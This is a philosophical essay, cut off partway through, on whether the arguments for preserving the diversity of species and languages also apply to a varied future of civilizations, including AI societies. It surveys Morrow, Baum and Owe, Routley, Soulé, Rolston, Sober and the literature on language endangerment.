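# Do the Arguments for Saving Species and Languages Apply to Future Civilizations?

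## What does it mean to carry these arguments over to future civilizations?

Many people hold that the variety of species, languages and cultures is good in itself. Environmental philosophers have argued over this claim about species for decades, and a smaller literature deals with cultures. Both debates concern kinds that exist now or did until recently. Advanced artificial intelligence raises a similar question about new kinds of civilization, meaning societies that have their own institutions, culture and values and can sustain themselves. Some might have biological members and others digital ones, perhaps far from Earth. Few authors have asked directly whether the reasons for wanting many species or languages are also reasons for wanting many such civilizations.

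Suppose that ten thousand star systems will one day hold one civilization each. In a varied future, the civilizations differ in their languages, arts, governments and ways of raising their young, and in some of them the members are software. In a uniform future, every system holds an exact copy of the same admirable civilization. The two futures have equal populations, and lives go just as well in one as in the other. Is the varied future better?

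The uniform future is an example of tiling, which Baum and Owe (2024) discuss in *On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity*. Tiling means filling the cosmos with copies of whichever arrangement of matter yields the most value. They imagine a genie who will rearrange the universe to suit any moral theory, an idea they took from debates about AI powerful enough to do something similar. If one arrangement produces more wellbeing than any other, a person who cares only about total wellbeing should ask the genie to repeat it everywhere. The choice between the two futures above is less demanding, because choosing variety requires no sacrifice. Anyone who sees no reason to prefer the varied future even then can hardly want to give anything up for variety.

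Those who do prefer the varied future need a reason, and species and languages are the obvious place to look for one, since people already judge that something is lost there even when no individual fares worse. Baum and Owe retell a case from the philosopher Neil Levy, in which an "assimilation machine" painlessly turns the willing members of a disadvantaged minority culture into members of the dominant one. The people may gain, but their culture disappears, and Baum and Owe share Levy's sense that this is bad. Welfare cannot explain that reaction, and whatever does explain it might also favour the varied future. Levy himself, however, doubts that the value of diversity accounts for all of our aversion to losing a culture.

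### Three conceptions of intrinsic value

"Good in itself" is the everyday phrase for intrinsic value, the value a thing has for its own sake, apart from its uses and effects. Instrumental value is the value a thing has as a means to something else, as a pen has for writing. Philosophers have often used "intrinsic" to mean much more than this, and *Towards a Consensus on the Intrinsic Value of Biodiversity* (Morrow, 2023) traces part of the long stalemate over biodiversity to people using the word in different senses. Morrow distinguishes three conceptions of intrinsic value.

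On the Kantian conception (a label for a school of thought, with no claim about what Kant meant), intrinsic value belongs to persons, or to a somewhat larger class such as sentient animals. Those who have it have moral standing, which means that others owe them duties and must take their interests into account. The Moorean conception, after the philosopher G. E. Moore, attaches intrinsic value to states of affairs. Such a state is objectively good, solely because of its internal properties, and its goodness gives people a reason to bring it about. Weak intrinsic value, Morrow's own proposal, has much weaker requirements and includes any value that is not instrumental. The bearer may be a person, a painting, an ecosystem or a property such as beauty, and the definition leaves open whether the value is objective or depends on people valuing it.

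How the two futures compare depends heavily on which conception one has in mind. The Kantian conception gives no reason to prefer either future, because all the inhabitants of both have moral standing, their numbers are equal, and variety itself has no interests to respect or neglect. The Moorean conception fits the choice well. Morrow suggests asking whether, all else being equal, a planet with more biodiversity would be better than one with much less, and comparing the two futures raises the same question on a larger scale. But a Moorean answer assumes that goodness can exist independently of any valuer, which many philosophers do not accept. On the weak conception, one can hold that the varied future contains something worth valuing for its own sake without settling the metaphysics. Morrow argues that biodiversity has value in this weak sense but probably not in the Kantian or Moorean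 sense.

Someone who learns that a thing has weak intrinsic value learns very little about how much value it has or what anyone ought to do. Morrow accepts this limitation and considers it an advantage. She writes that if an art museum catches fire, the people inside come before the paintings, though the paintings may still matter for their own sake. A defender of varied civilizations who relies on the weak conception has therefore shown that variety is one of the things to weigh, but still has to show that it matters much.

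The distinction between intrinsic and final value matters particularly for old languages and civilizations. Baum and Owe use the example of Napoleon's hat, which they take from the philosophers Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen. People value the hat as an end, but only because Napoleon wore it, and they would not value an identical hat with a different history in the same way. In strict usage, the hat therefore has "final" value, the value of something wanted as an end, but not intrinsic value, which must come only from a thing's internal properties. Morrow does not require this, so her weak conception of intrinsic value includes the hat. So an argument for saving a language because people have spoken it for a thousand years can count as an argument from weak intrinsic value, though it may not apply to a new civilization.

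### Diversity as a property of groups

Baum and Owe say that diversity belongs to a collection, which they call a "group object", in the way that height or weight belongs to a single thing. We can ask how diverse a frog and a human are together, but it makes no sense to ask this of a frog alone unless we mean the microorganisms in its gut. Morrow similarly says that biodiversity is more like the age structure of a town than like the town itself. Some of the confusion here comes from the word "biodiversity", which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity*, can mean either the collection of species or the amount of variation in it.

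A duty to a community does not automatically imply a duty to the community's properties, so even someone who thinks that each civilization has moral standing needs a further argument for caring about the variety among them. The value of variety can also differ from the value of the kinds. Morrow points out that when a species dies out in one valley and lives on in the next, the valley loses variety but no species goes extinct. Similarly, a cluster of stars could lose its only society of a certain sort while hundreds like it carried on elsewhere. In the uniform future, nothing is wrong with any one of the copies, and if the varied future also includes the copied civilization, a visitor who saw only that civilization's system could not tell which future it belonged to.

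How diverse a future is also depends on the level at which one looks. The copied civilization could contain a thousand languages, which would make every system in the uniform future as mixed as a great port city, but the systems would still not differ from one another.

The usual starting point for measuring such differences is Stirling's *A general framework for analysing diversity in science, technology and society* (2007), which identifies three properties that are each necessary but not sufficient for diversity. Variety is the number of kinds, balance is how evenly the group's members are divided among them, and disparity is how different the kinds are from each other. Increasing any one of these while the others stay fixed makes a group more diverse.

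The simplest form of Rao-Stirling diversity gives a single figure for how varied a group of societies is. It is the average difference between two societies drawn at random, with the first put back before the second is drawn, on a scale where 0 means the same kind and 1 means as unlike as possible. For example, if a group of ten has eight farming republics, one monastic order and one digital collective, the chance of drawing the same kind twice is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.66. If the three kinds differ completely, the group's diversity is 1 − 0.66 = 0.34.

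| Ten societies | Number of kinds | Societies of each kind | Difference between kinds | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All republics | 1 | 10 | none | 0 |
| Mostly republics | 3 | 8, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.34 |
| Evenly mixed | 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 1 | 0.66 |
| Evenly mixed, kinds much alike | 3 | 4, 3, 3 | 0.2 | 0.13 |
| Republics and orders only | 2 | 5, 5 | 1 | 0.50 |

In the last row, two evenly matched kinds score higher than three kinds of which two are rare. Someone who cares most about how many kinds survive would reverse that ranking. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, describes how to combine variety and balance as a dilemma that Rao-Stirling diversity leaves unsolved, and he prefers to measure the three components separately. Baum and Owe are unsure whether more balance is always better. Their tentative intuition is that, given a hundred places to fill, they would choose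 80 to 90 kinds over a hundred, so that some kinds could be more numerous than others, because they find the pattern of a perfectly even collection monotonous.

These disputes don't affect the opening choice, because a collection of exact copies ranks last on every one of the measures. They would matter a great deal in choosing between two futures that both contain some variety. So would the prior question of what counts as a kind. Heyd (2010), in *Cultural diversity and biodiversity*, thinks nobody can answer that question without first deciding which differences are worth caring about.

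### Better for whom?

On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for someone. Such a view gives no reason to prefer either future in the opening choice, because welfare is equal and the two futures would contain different people, so no one in the uniform future would have done better in the varied one. Heyd cites the political theorist Brian Barry, who argued that a more culturally diverse world is not more valuable as such, because one must always ask for whom it is richer. Those who believe in impersonal value hold that an outcome can be better even if it is better for nobody. Heyd's example is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who called it a "cosmic shame" when human beings drive a species to extinction, whether or not the species had any scientific or aesthetic value for them.

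This distinction does not fully match the one between intrinsic and instrumental value. Heyd allows that people may value diversity for its own sake even though its value depends on there being people to appreciate it. He compares it to the treasures of the Louvre, which he thinks would be worth nothing in a world without human beings. A person-affecting thinker can therefore care about diversity for more than its usefulness, but cannot easily call the uniform future worse when nobody in it is missing anything.

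Heyd also finds that defenders of species sometimes appeal to impersonal value, whereas defenders of cultures nearly always appeal to the rights and interests of their members. This makes it harder to carry the arguments over to future civilizations, which look more like cultures than like species. Preferring a more varied future when welfare is equal requires an impersonal argument, and people make such arguments more often about species.

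### The comparison in two United Nations texts

The comparison between species and cultures already appears in official documents. In the preamble of the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, the parties declare themselves "conscious of the intrinsic value of biological diversity" and list nine other kinds of value, from ecological and economic to recreational and aesthetic. The Convention had 168 signatures by June 1993 and came into force that December. According to Baum and Owe, every UN member state except the United States has ratified it. The signatories did not define intrinsic value or argue for it. They also did not let it override everything else, since the same preamble makes economic development and ending poverty the "first and overriding priorities" of developing countries. Their position is close to the modest one Morrow defends.

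On 2 November 2001, the member states of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, adopted the *Universal Declaration on Cultural Diversity* by acclamation. Under Article 1, cultural diversity, as a source of exchange, innovation and creativity, is "as necessary for humankind as biodiversity is for nature". Heyd reads this as an attempt to give the case for preserving cultures the firmer scientific basis of the case for preserving species.

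Read together, the two texts show that governments have recognized cultural diversity as useful, but not as good in itself. Article 1 calls it necessary for something else, which is an instrumental claim, and so is the claim in Article 3 that cultural diversity widens everyone's options. Article 4 comes closer to a claim of principle when it calls the defence of cultural diversity an "ethical imperative", but it ties that imperative to human dignity and forbids anyone to invoke diversity against human rights, so its moral concern is for persons. The phrase "intrinsic value" comes from the text about species, and the text about cultures compares cultural diversity with biodiversity only in its usefulness.

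Even the usefulness is less certain than the wording suggests. Morrow notes that an ecosystem can lose or replace many species and keep working, and that ecologists still disagree about how much ecosystems depend on variety itself. If biodiversity is less necessary for nature than the drafters assumed, then calling a culture equally necessary for humankind does little to support preserving it.

### Testing the transfer premise by premise

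A resemblance between species, cultures and civilizations settles nothing by itself. The useful procedure is to write out the premises of an argument and then ask which of them remain true of AI-era civilizations, meaning those whose members, culture or government depend on advanced AI, including societies made up of AIs. Article 1 makes a convenient trial. Set out in steps, its reasoning is roughly this:

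1. Contact between unlike cultures produces exchange, innovation and creativity.
2. Humankind needs exchange, innovation and creativity.
3. So humankind needs unlike cultures.

Premise 1 is plausible on Earth, where ideas and people travel quickly. But two civilizations a thousand light-years apart would wait two thousand years for the answer to a question, and most of the exchange UNESCO had in mind would be impossible between them. Premise 2 is about human beings. A society of AIs might need outside ideas as much as any human society does, or it might generate enough novelty on its own, and we don't yet know which. Even if both premises hold everywhere, the conclusion is about what a population needs to do well, and the opening choice already stipulates that both populations do equally well. The argument may give a good reason to want several civilizations within reach of one another, but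 it gives no reason to prefer the varied future when welfare is equal.

Some environmental philosophers hold that biodiversity is valuable because it is an essential part of nature, which is itself valuable. Baum and Owe applied this reasoning to other kinds of diversity, cautioning that those philosophers might not agree with the extension. The same caution applies to every extension to civilizations. Baum and Owe found that the argument depends on whether the whole is valuable. A variety of silverware may be essential to a formal dining room, but that makes the variety intrinsically valuable only if formal dining rooms are. Using the argument for civilizations therefore requires showing that ten thousand societies scattered among the stars, most of them out of touch with one another, form a whole, and that this whole is valuable.

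## Why is the variety of species said to be good in itself?

The Devil's Hole pupfish can live in water several times saltier than the sea, and its unusual kidney might one day help doctors treat renal disease. But according to *Intrinsic Value in Nature*, a conservationist named Pister devoted himself to saving desert fishes because he thought they had intrinsic value, whether or not anyone found a use for them. He had trouble explaining this to colleagues and the public, one of whom told him, "When you start talking about morality and ethics, you lose me."

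Philosophers and biologists have offered several arguments for beliefs like Pister's. Some depend on facts about living things and would need work to apply to anything else. Others hardly refer to life and could, with little change, support a preference for having many kinds of civilization.

### Why usefulness may not be enough

The usual public case for protecting species is that ecosystems supply people with food, clean water, pollination and much else, and that they need many species to do it. Morrow (2022), in *A Scale Problem with the Ecosystem Services Argument for Protecting Biodiversity*, sets out this case with a step that its supporters rarely state, which is premise 3 here:

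1. An ecosystem with more species provides more of these services.
2. People have good reason to want the services.
3. When species die out worldwide, individual ecosystems end up with fewer species.
4. So people have good reason to protect the worldwide variety of species.

Most of the evidence for premise 1 comes from field experiments in which ecologists vary the number of species in small plots and track a simple measure, such as the total weight of living matter, over time. Plots with more species generally do better, although the gains sometimes level off. Morrow doubts that these results tell us much about whole ecosystems, because many of the plots were in temperate grassland and often contained plants but no grazers or predators. Many species also have the same function as others. Many different plants could make up a wetland that keeps water clean, so losing a few of them makes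 little difference to the water. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biodiversity Preservation* adds that people get most ecosystem services from fairly simple systems, such as salt marshes and farmland.

Morrow thinks premise 3 is even weaker. Suppose that ten islands each have twenty species found nowhere else. Traders then bring the same twenty hardy species to every island, and these replace the natives. Each island still has twenty species, but the total has fallen from two hundred to twenty. Something like this may be happening on Earth. Morrow cites two large reviews of field studies, by Vellend and colleagues (2013) and Dornelas and colleagues (2014), which found no average decline in the number of species at local sites even though the global number is falling. Other ecologists question whether those sites were representative, and a study that tracked land use found much larger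 local losses. But where local losses are severe, the main causes seem to be farming, building, climate change and invasive species rather than extinctions elsewhere in the world.

Civilizations could show the same gap, since a uniform future could still give every society plenty of variety within its own reach.

Some defenders of species appeal to caution instead, arguing that we should keep them all because nobody knows which will turn out to matter. Morrow replies that this argument weakens as biologists learn more, since they may well find that most species are of no use to us. She has more sympathy for a global version of an analogy by Anne and Paul Ehrlich, who compared species to the rivets in an aeroplane, which can lose some and keep flying but will crash if it loses too many. If the loss of species could push the whole planet past a tipping point, everyone would have a reason to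 stop it. Morrow considers this inconclusive for now, because climate change and the destruction of ecosystems seem to be driving extinctions more than extinctions are driving them.

Morrow agrees that people badly need pollinating insects and that a very large loss of species would do great harm, but she argues that usefulness gives no reason to protect the many species that nobody needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this reasoning to that of a government that looks after its citizens only because healthy workers raise revenue, and so has little reason to look after people too old or too ill to work. Anyone who also wants to protect the redundant species needs a different kind of argument.

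### The last man and the last people

In 1973 the philosopher Richard Routley imagined the last survivor of a collapsed world, who goes about killing every plant and animal he can, painlessly if need be. Routley thought that the man acts wrongly, although there is nobody left for him to wrong. Lamb (2018), in *The Last Man*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. If people may do whatever they like as long as they don't harm others or do themselves irreparable harm, then the last man may do what he does.
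2. The last man may not do it.
3. So it is false that people may do whatever they like within those limits.

Routley regarded the principle in premise 1 as central to Western ethics, so he concluded that the West needed a new ethic. The man's victims can be of no further use to anybody, so their usefulness cannot explain why killing them is wrong. Later philosophers explained it by appealing to intrinsic value, which Lamb notes the 1973 paper never mentions.

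The last man tries to kill everything, so even someone who valued life but did not care how many kinds of it there were would condemn him. This weakens the example as an argument for variety. Another of Routley's examples bears more directly on variety. A large population learns that radiation has left everyone sterile. These last people humanely exterminate the wild animals, empty the seas of fish, farm all the arable land and turn the remaining forests into quarries and plantations. They may have decent motives, such as meeting their reasonable needs, but Routley held that they still behave badly, partly because they simplify the ecosystems they leave behind.

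The last people leave a planet with plenty of living things but far fewer species. Yet they also destroy wilderness, beauty and many animals, and a reader who disapproves of them may be reacting to any of these losses. To test variety alone, we would have to change the case so that the last people replace a rainforest with an equally wild and beautiful forest of fewer species, and no animal suffers or dies early. Fewer readers would feel sure that this was wrong.

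The argument depends on how readers feel about the case, and Routley's critic Don Mannison asked what one could say to people who feel differently. Showing that most people disapprove would not show that they are right to. The same difficulty affects most arguments about intrinsic value, including arguments against it, so it hardly counts against Routley in particular. But it means his example will persuade only people who already share his reaction.

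Routley's colleague Stanley Benn applied the example to art. He suggested that if everyone were certain to die next Christmas Day, anyone who cared about art would also regret it if some outstanding works were to perish at the same moment. Lamb doubts that many people share this intuition. Those who do already accept that what the last man destroys need not be alive for its loss to matter, and they could apply the same reasoning to the libraries and cities of a vanished civilization.

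### Soulé's postulates

The biologist Soulé (1985), in *What is Conservation Biology?*, set out the principles of a new science whose practitioners often have to act before they know all the facts. He compared its relation to the rest of biology with that of surgery to physiology. Alongside his scientific principles he listed four judgements of value:

1. The diversity of organisms is good.
2. Ecological complexity is good.
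3. Evolution is good.
4. Biotic diversity has intrinsic value, whatever its usefulness.

Soulé called the last of these the most fundamental. He did not derive it from anything, and he admitted that nobody can test or prove that diversity is good. The philosopher Odenbaugh quotes Arne Naess, a founder of the deep ecology movement, who compared conservation biology to cancer research. Conservation biologists take the value of diversity for granted, just as cancer researchers take it for granted that cancer is worth fighting. That may be a sensible way to run a science, but it doesn't give outsiders a reason to believe that diversity is good.

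Soulé offered some hints about why diversity might be good. He noted that people enjoy variety, and that American zoos had been drawing over 100 million visits a year and national parks over 200 million. He also suggested that a taste for varied surroundings might be genetic, since our ancestors lived off a wide range of habitats. These points may explain why people believe that diversity is good, but they don't show that it is, and minds with a different history might have no such taste.

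He came closer to an argument when he wrote that a species has a value "neither conferred nor revocable", which comes from its long evolutionary heritage and potential, or even from its mere existence. The difference between these two sources hardly matters for species, since every living species has both, but it matters a great deal for civilizations, because a society of AIs founded last year would exist without a long evolutionary heritage. If mere existence were enough, brands of soft drink would also have intrinsic value, so something further must explain why existence counts for species.

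Soulé's third postulate rests on an inference. He asked how anyone could stay neutral about evolution, since life is good and evolution produced it. The ecologist Newman, in *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, rejects the same inference when people make it about ecosystems. Producing something valuable makes a thing useful, but it may have no value of its own. His objection seems to apply equally to Soulé. It would also apply to anyone who valued a civilization only because it might give rise to others.

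Soulé objected to "untimely" extinctions, not to extinction as such, because in nature new species normally make up for those that are lost. He wanted to protect continuing variety and the process that renews it. Someone with the same attitude to civilizations could accept that some would end, as long as new and different ones kept appearing. Soulé also thought that local variety could be misleading. Sydney, Cape Town, Athens and Miami are full of exotic plants, and many cities now have more kinds of tree than the habitat they replaced. But the roses and bougainvilleas are much the same everywhere, and Soulé counted that sameness as a loss.

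### Lineages and rich systems

Holmes Rolston's article on duties to endangered species appeared in the same issue of *BioScience* as Soulé's. Rolston gave a fuller account of why a species might matter, which we can set out like this:

1. A species is a historical lineage, a form of life that each generation inherits and passes on.
2. Such a lineage is a long natural achievement, and it is good for its own sake.
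3. When an individual dies, the lineage goes on, but extinction ends it along with everything it might have become.
4. So extinction destroys something good over and above the individuals who die.

Premise 1 is close to ordinary biology, and most of the controversy is about premise 2. Newman argues that an ecosystem can work well or badly without anything being good or bad *for* it, because it has no experiences or welfare. One could say the same of a lineage. Rolston's defenders would have to answer that an achievement can be worth keeping even though it does not benefit the thing that carries it, as people commonly believe of cathedrals.

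Rolston argues for the value of each species, not of the variety among them. If every lineage is good, a world that keeps them all will be varied, but the variety is a by-product. The argument extends fairly easily to a civilization that has inherited its ways of life over many generations. Whether it extends to one that engineers designed all at once depends on how important the word "natural" is in premise 2.

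The philosophers Peter Miller and Gregory Mikkelson start from whole systems instead. As Baum and Owe summarize them, they find intrinsic value in the richness of ecological systems and treat biodiversity as one aspect of that richness. They reason, roughly, that richer natural systems are better and that losing species makes a system less rich. Such theories emphasize the connections between living things, so variety has no separate value. A warehouse of frozen embryos from a million species would be very diverse, but it would lack most of what makes a forest rich.

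Baum and Owe object that, on such a theory, every essential part of a good system has the same kind of value, so the theory is not really about diversity. Richness theorists could accept this. Another philosopher, Katie McShane, imagines a world with so many and such different kinds of things that it has hardly any unity, and she thinks it would have too much biodiversity. Baum and Owe attribute the harm to ecosystems that no longer function properly, but richness theorists could easily explain it by saying that the loss of unity is bad in itself.

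A richness theory need not mention life, so its supporters could apply it to a society. It would favour civilizations that are internally complex and varied, but would give less support to variety among civilizations that never meet.

### Variety among good things

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an argument that is about variety from the start:

1. Every living thing is good in itself.
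2. A world with good things of more different kinds is better than a world with good things of fewer kinds.
3. So a world with more biodiversity is better than one with less.

Premise 1 is biocentrism, which the philosopher Paul Taylor defended by arguing that every organism can fare better or worse. Sceptics ask why a tapeworm's interests should carry any moral weight. The encyclopedia's best answer on behalf of biocentrists is to ask what makes humans worthier, since the traits people usually cite, such as rationality and language, happen to be typically human ones.

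The case for premise 2 starts from the fact that people often choose an assortment of things they like over a larger number of the same thing. According to the encyclopedia, if that preference survived careful reflection among people of many periods and cultures, variety among good things would itself be good. Nobody has shown that it does survive, so premise 2 remains conditional. Baum and Owe trace the idea that variety is good in itself to Thomas Aquinas, who held that an angel is better than a stone but denied that two angels must therefore be better than an angel and a stone.

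Of these arguments, this one is the easiest to extend to civilizations, because only premise 1 mentions life. Someone who thinks that many civilizations are each good can substitute that claim for biocentrism and conclude that, other things equal, a future with more kinds of good civilization is better. The new premise 1 is also less controversial than the old one, since few people who doubt the value of tapeworms would doubt the value of a flourishing society. The extended argument therefore depends on premise 2. A critic might say that people like assortments only because they get bored, in which case their preference is no evidence that a more varied world is better.

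### Morrow's cumulative argument

In her 2023 paper, Morrow gives several considerations that she believes together put the burden of proof on anyone who denies that biodiversity has weak intrinsic value. She thinks no single argument settles the question.

She begins with properties that people often associate with intrinsic value. The variety of life is beautiful, unique, complex, intellectually interesting and hard to replace, and it has ties to cultural heritage. She then argues from what people believe:

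1. Many people, including conservation biologists, sincerely believe that biodiversity has intrinsic value.
2. When many people sincerely believe this of something, and the belief is a reasonable one to act on, we should collectively act as if it is true.
3. So we should collectively act as if biodiversity has intrinsic value.

Morrow supports premise 1 with a survey of conservation biologists, some international documents and her own conversations. These are weak evidence about the general public, as she more or less admits. For premise 2, she must explain when it is reasonable to act on a belief, since people have also sincerely valued terrible things. She offers three possible tests. A belief may pass because holding it is admirable, and she thinks that valuing the variety of life shows care for nature and good taste. It may also pass because ignoring it would be riskier than acting on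 it, or because ignoring it would be unfair, given that environmental decisions already take account of many disputed values, such as indigenous traditions and national symbols.

Morrow argues that if biodiversity is valuable and we treat it as worthless, we make a serious moral error, whereas if it is worthless and we protect it, we may only waste money. But wasting money can matter morally too, if it could have fed or cured people. Morrow replies that accepting intrinsic value still lets us weigh the costs, whereas rejecting it forces us to leave something out of the weighing. This is a good reason to give variety some weight, but not much of a reason to spend heavily on it.

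Some of these considerations apply to civilizations better than others. A varied set of civilizations could easily be beautiful, complex and hard to replace. The argument from caution also works well when choosing the varied future requires no sacrifice, because then nothing would be wasted. But the argument from sincere belief does not yet apply, because few people have any opinion about how varied the civilizations of the far future should be. Premise 1 would therefore be false if it were about those civilizations.

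### Sober's objection

In 1986 the philosopher Elliott Sober pointed out that the value of variety fits badly with what environmentalists care about. In outline, his objection runs:

1. Suppose that what matters is the variety of species as a whole.
2. The world has millions of species, so losing one hardly changes that variety.
3. Then losing one species is hardly bad at all.
4. But environmentalists regard the loss of each species as serious.
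5. So the value of variety cannot explain their concern.

The arithmetic supports Sober. Suppose there are five million species, all equally common and equally different from each other. One extinction would reduce their number by 0.00002 per cent and their Rao-Stirling diversity by about four parts in a hundred trillion. However much we might plausibly value variety as a whole, a loss of that size would not seem tragic.

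Taking the differences between species into account helps somewhat. Baum and Owe think it better, other things equal, to save a rodent and a frog than a rodent and a marsupial, because a frog is less like a rodent than a marsupial is. On that view, losing the only surviving species of an ancient branch of life is worse than losing one beetle species among thousands of similar ones. But environmentalists mind losing the beetle species too, and giving more weight to distinctive species makes their concern even harder to explain.

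Baum and Owe accept Sober's reasoning but deny that it threatens the value of variety. They reply that it shows only that some environmentalists must also value something else, perhaps the species themselves, as Rolston does. This reply seems right. Variety may also explain concern about the overall extinction trend better than the value of single species can. According to an international assessment that Morrow cites, about a quarter of the species in the best-studied groups face extinction, and someone may be troubled by that trend without mourning any particular species.

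Sober's objection limits what a defender of variety can claim. Levy made the same point about cultures, and it applies to civilizations whenever there are many of them. If there are ten thousand different civilizations, the value of variety gives only a slight reason to save any one of them, but the reason is much stronger when there are few. If there are three equally common and completely different kinds and one disappears, the Rao-Stirling score drops by a quarter, from 0.67 to 0.50. Variety could therefore matter most early on, when only a handful of civilizations exist and each differs greatly from the others.

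### Other sceptics

The philosopher Donald Maier, whose argument Morrow discusses, holds that things have value only when actual human beings value them, and that people's values adapt to the world they grow up in. Children born into a world with few species will not miss the rest, so the loss will not be a problem for them. Morrow replies that the same reasoning would support any policy. If we protected species instead, future people would grow up among them and value them. At most, Maier has shown that future people will accept whatever we leave them. Much the same exchange applies to the varied and uniform futures, whose inhabitants might be equally content with what they inherit.

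Maier also doubts that variety, as opposed to the creatures that vary, can have intrinsic value. Morrow's weak conception of intrinsic value avoids this objection because it allows properties, such as variety, to have such value.

Carlos Santana argues that the concept of biodiversity is too unclear to guide conservation. Morrow answers that the number of species is clear enough for us to ask whether it matters, even if biologists disagree about how to count. Santana's other worry is harder to dismiss. If the number of species has value, we should apparently add new ones wherever we can, which is not what conservationists want. Morrow thinks the problem comes from looking at one place at a time. Importing common species into a valley raises the number there but makes the valley more like everywhere else. Her answer deals with imported species, but it would not rule out manufacturing new ones.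 Anyone who values variety among civilizations directly faces the same question of whether variety is a reason to create new ones, because many of the civilizations would be new.

In *Defending Biodiversity* (2017), Jonathan Newman, Gary Varner and Stefan Linquist argue that ecological wholes have no intrinsic value. Morrow replies that their argument is about moral standing, which something can lack and still have weak intrinsic value. Newman has since responded to the Conguillío Statement, in which 33 ecologists told their colleagues to consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems. He complains that ecologists keep making such claims without defending them. If they mean only that people value ecosystems for their own sake, he argues, the claim is plainly true but gives no reason to anyone who does not already value them that way. If they mean that ecosystems have a value that binds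 everybody, they must explain where that value comes from, given that ecosystems have no welfare.

Newman illustrates the problem with a rainforest reserve whose managers forbid an indigenous community to hunt or clear land there. If both the forest and the community have intrinsic value, the managers cannot decide what to do by appealing to intrinsic value. Morrow would agree, since she never expected it to settle such conflicts. They differ mainly over how useful it is to establish the weak claim. Morrow believes that agreement on it could justify a serious effort to reduce extinctions, while Newman thinks conservationists can defend their goals without basing them on intrinsic value. His paper concerns ecosystems, but a strong claim about the variety of species or civilizations would be at least as hard to defend, since variety, like an ecosystem, has no welfare.

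### Which premises mention life or evolution?

The table sorts the main premises by whether they mention life or evolution. The last column lists what someone would have to add or change to apply each premise to civilizations, an extension its author may not have endorsed.

| Premise | Defender | Mentions life or evolution? | To cover civilizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroying living things is wrong even if nobody is left to mind | Routley | Yes | Share Benn's intuition about art, or a similar one |
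| A species has value because of its evolutionary heritage | Soulé | Yes | Count cultural history as heritage |
| A lineage is a natural achievement, good for its own sake | Rolston | Yes | Allow inheritance by teaching or copying |
| Every living thing is good in itself | Taylor | Yes | Replace it with the claim that each civilization is good |
| Rich, connected systems are good | Miller and Mikkelson | Only in its ecological form | Show that the civilizations are connected |
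| More kinds of good things are better than fewer | Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | No | Nothing |
| Beauty, complexity and irreplaceability point to intrinsic value | Morrow | No | Show that varied civilizations have these properties |
| We should act on a sincere, widespread and reasonable belief | Morrow | No | Find enough people who hold the belief |
| It is safer to overvalue something than to undervalue it | Morrow | No | Keep the cost to people low |

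The premises that mention life best explain why each extinction seems serious, because they attribute value to the species or the organism. The general premises mostly concern collections, so Sober's point that one loss among many is small applies to them. Someone who relies only on the general premises can prefer a varied future to a uniform one but cannot say much about why a particular civilization should survive. To say more, they would need a counterpart to Rolston's claim about lineages that does not depend on biological descent. Languages are the obvious place to look for one, since people inherit them by learning.

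## What is lost when a language or culture disappears and nobody is worse off?

If a language is worth saving because each generation inherits it and passes it on, any society that brings up its young in its own ways may be worth saving for the same reason. Linguists have often borrowed arguments for saving species. Malik (2011), in *Romancing the Tongue*, quotes the linguist David Crystal, who thinks we should care about a dying language for the same reason as a dying species, because its loss "reduces the diversity of our planet".

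When a language disappears, its speakers have usually faced poverty, contempt or force, so it is hard to tell whether we regret losing the language or how others treated its speakers. Levy's assimilation machine separates these regrets, because everyone who uses it does so willingly and may even gain. But first we need to know what is happening to actual languages and why people want to prevent their loss.

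### How fast are languages disappearing?

The best-known warning came from *Endangered Languages* (Hale, Krauss and colleagues, 1992), a set of essays in the journal *Language*. In one essay, Michael Krauss of the University of Alaska called a language moribund if children had stopped learning it as their mother tongue, endangered if they would probably stop during the coming century, and safe if it had official support or very many speakers. He counted 149 of the 187 indigenous languages still spoken in the United States and Canada as moribund.

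Figures for the whole world were much rougher. Krauss started from an estimate of 6,000 languages, guessed that half would be extinct within a century, and thought only about 600 were safe. He concluded that if things went on as they were, the coming century would bring "either the death or the doom" of 90 per cent of languages. Official lists then classed 7.4 per cent of mammal species and 2.7 per cent of bird species as endangered or threatened, and Krauss asked why linguists were so much quieter than biologists. He added in a footnote that many biologists expected far more extinctions than those lists implied.

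A more recent forecast is less drastic. In 2022, *What is the future of the world's linguistic diversity?* summarized a study that identified roads and formal education among the main threats to small languages. According to the study, there are over 7,000 languages, about half are endangered, and 1,500 could no longer be spoken by the end of this century. That is about a fifth of the total, whereas Krauss expected half to disappear, but it would still mean losing about nineteen languages a year.

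New languages also appear. Berreby points out in *Can a Language Be Endangered* that the mixing of peoples over the last four centuries has produced more than a hundred, including Haitian Creole and Tok Pisin, a language of Papua New Guinea that did not exist 150 years ago. He wonders whether humanity invents the languages it needs. But a hundred languages in four centuries is about one every four years, so at the predicted rate of loss, new languages would replace only a tiny fraction of the old ones.

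Researchers have borrowed methods as well as arguments from conservation biology. According to *Language endangerment*, a review of these methods, some of the statistical techniques help identify what puts languages at risk, but the criteria for listing threatened species and the models of population survival may be much less useful. One difference is that a species dies out only when all its members die, whereas a community can lose its language while its population grows and nobody comes to harm.

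### Four reasons to keep a language alive

People who want to save languages often give several reasons at once. Davis (2026) sorts through these reasons in *Endangered Languages and the Efforts to Preserve Them*, writing as a sympathetic outsider to linguistics. Here we group them into four: the knowledge a language holds, the interests and identity of its speakers, redress for coercion, and the value of the language itself.

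Some of this knowledge is about language in general. Ken Hale, who organized the 1992 essays, gave an example from grammar. English distinguishes "cat" from "cats", but we could never learn from English alone whether the basic contrast is between one and more than one, or between many and fewer than many. Hopi, a language of Arizona, has both contrasts. Hale argued that one appears in words like "this" and "that" and the other in verbs, and that Hopi speakers indicate exactly two things by combining "not singular" with "not plural". Speakers also know a great deal about their surroundings. Davis quotes a report by Judith Thurman that traditional healers led drug researchers to the rosy periwinkle, from which the researchers isolated a treatment for Hodgkin's disease.

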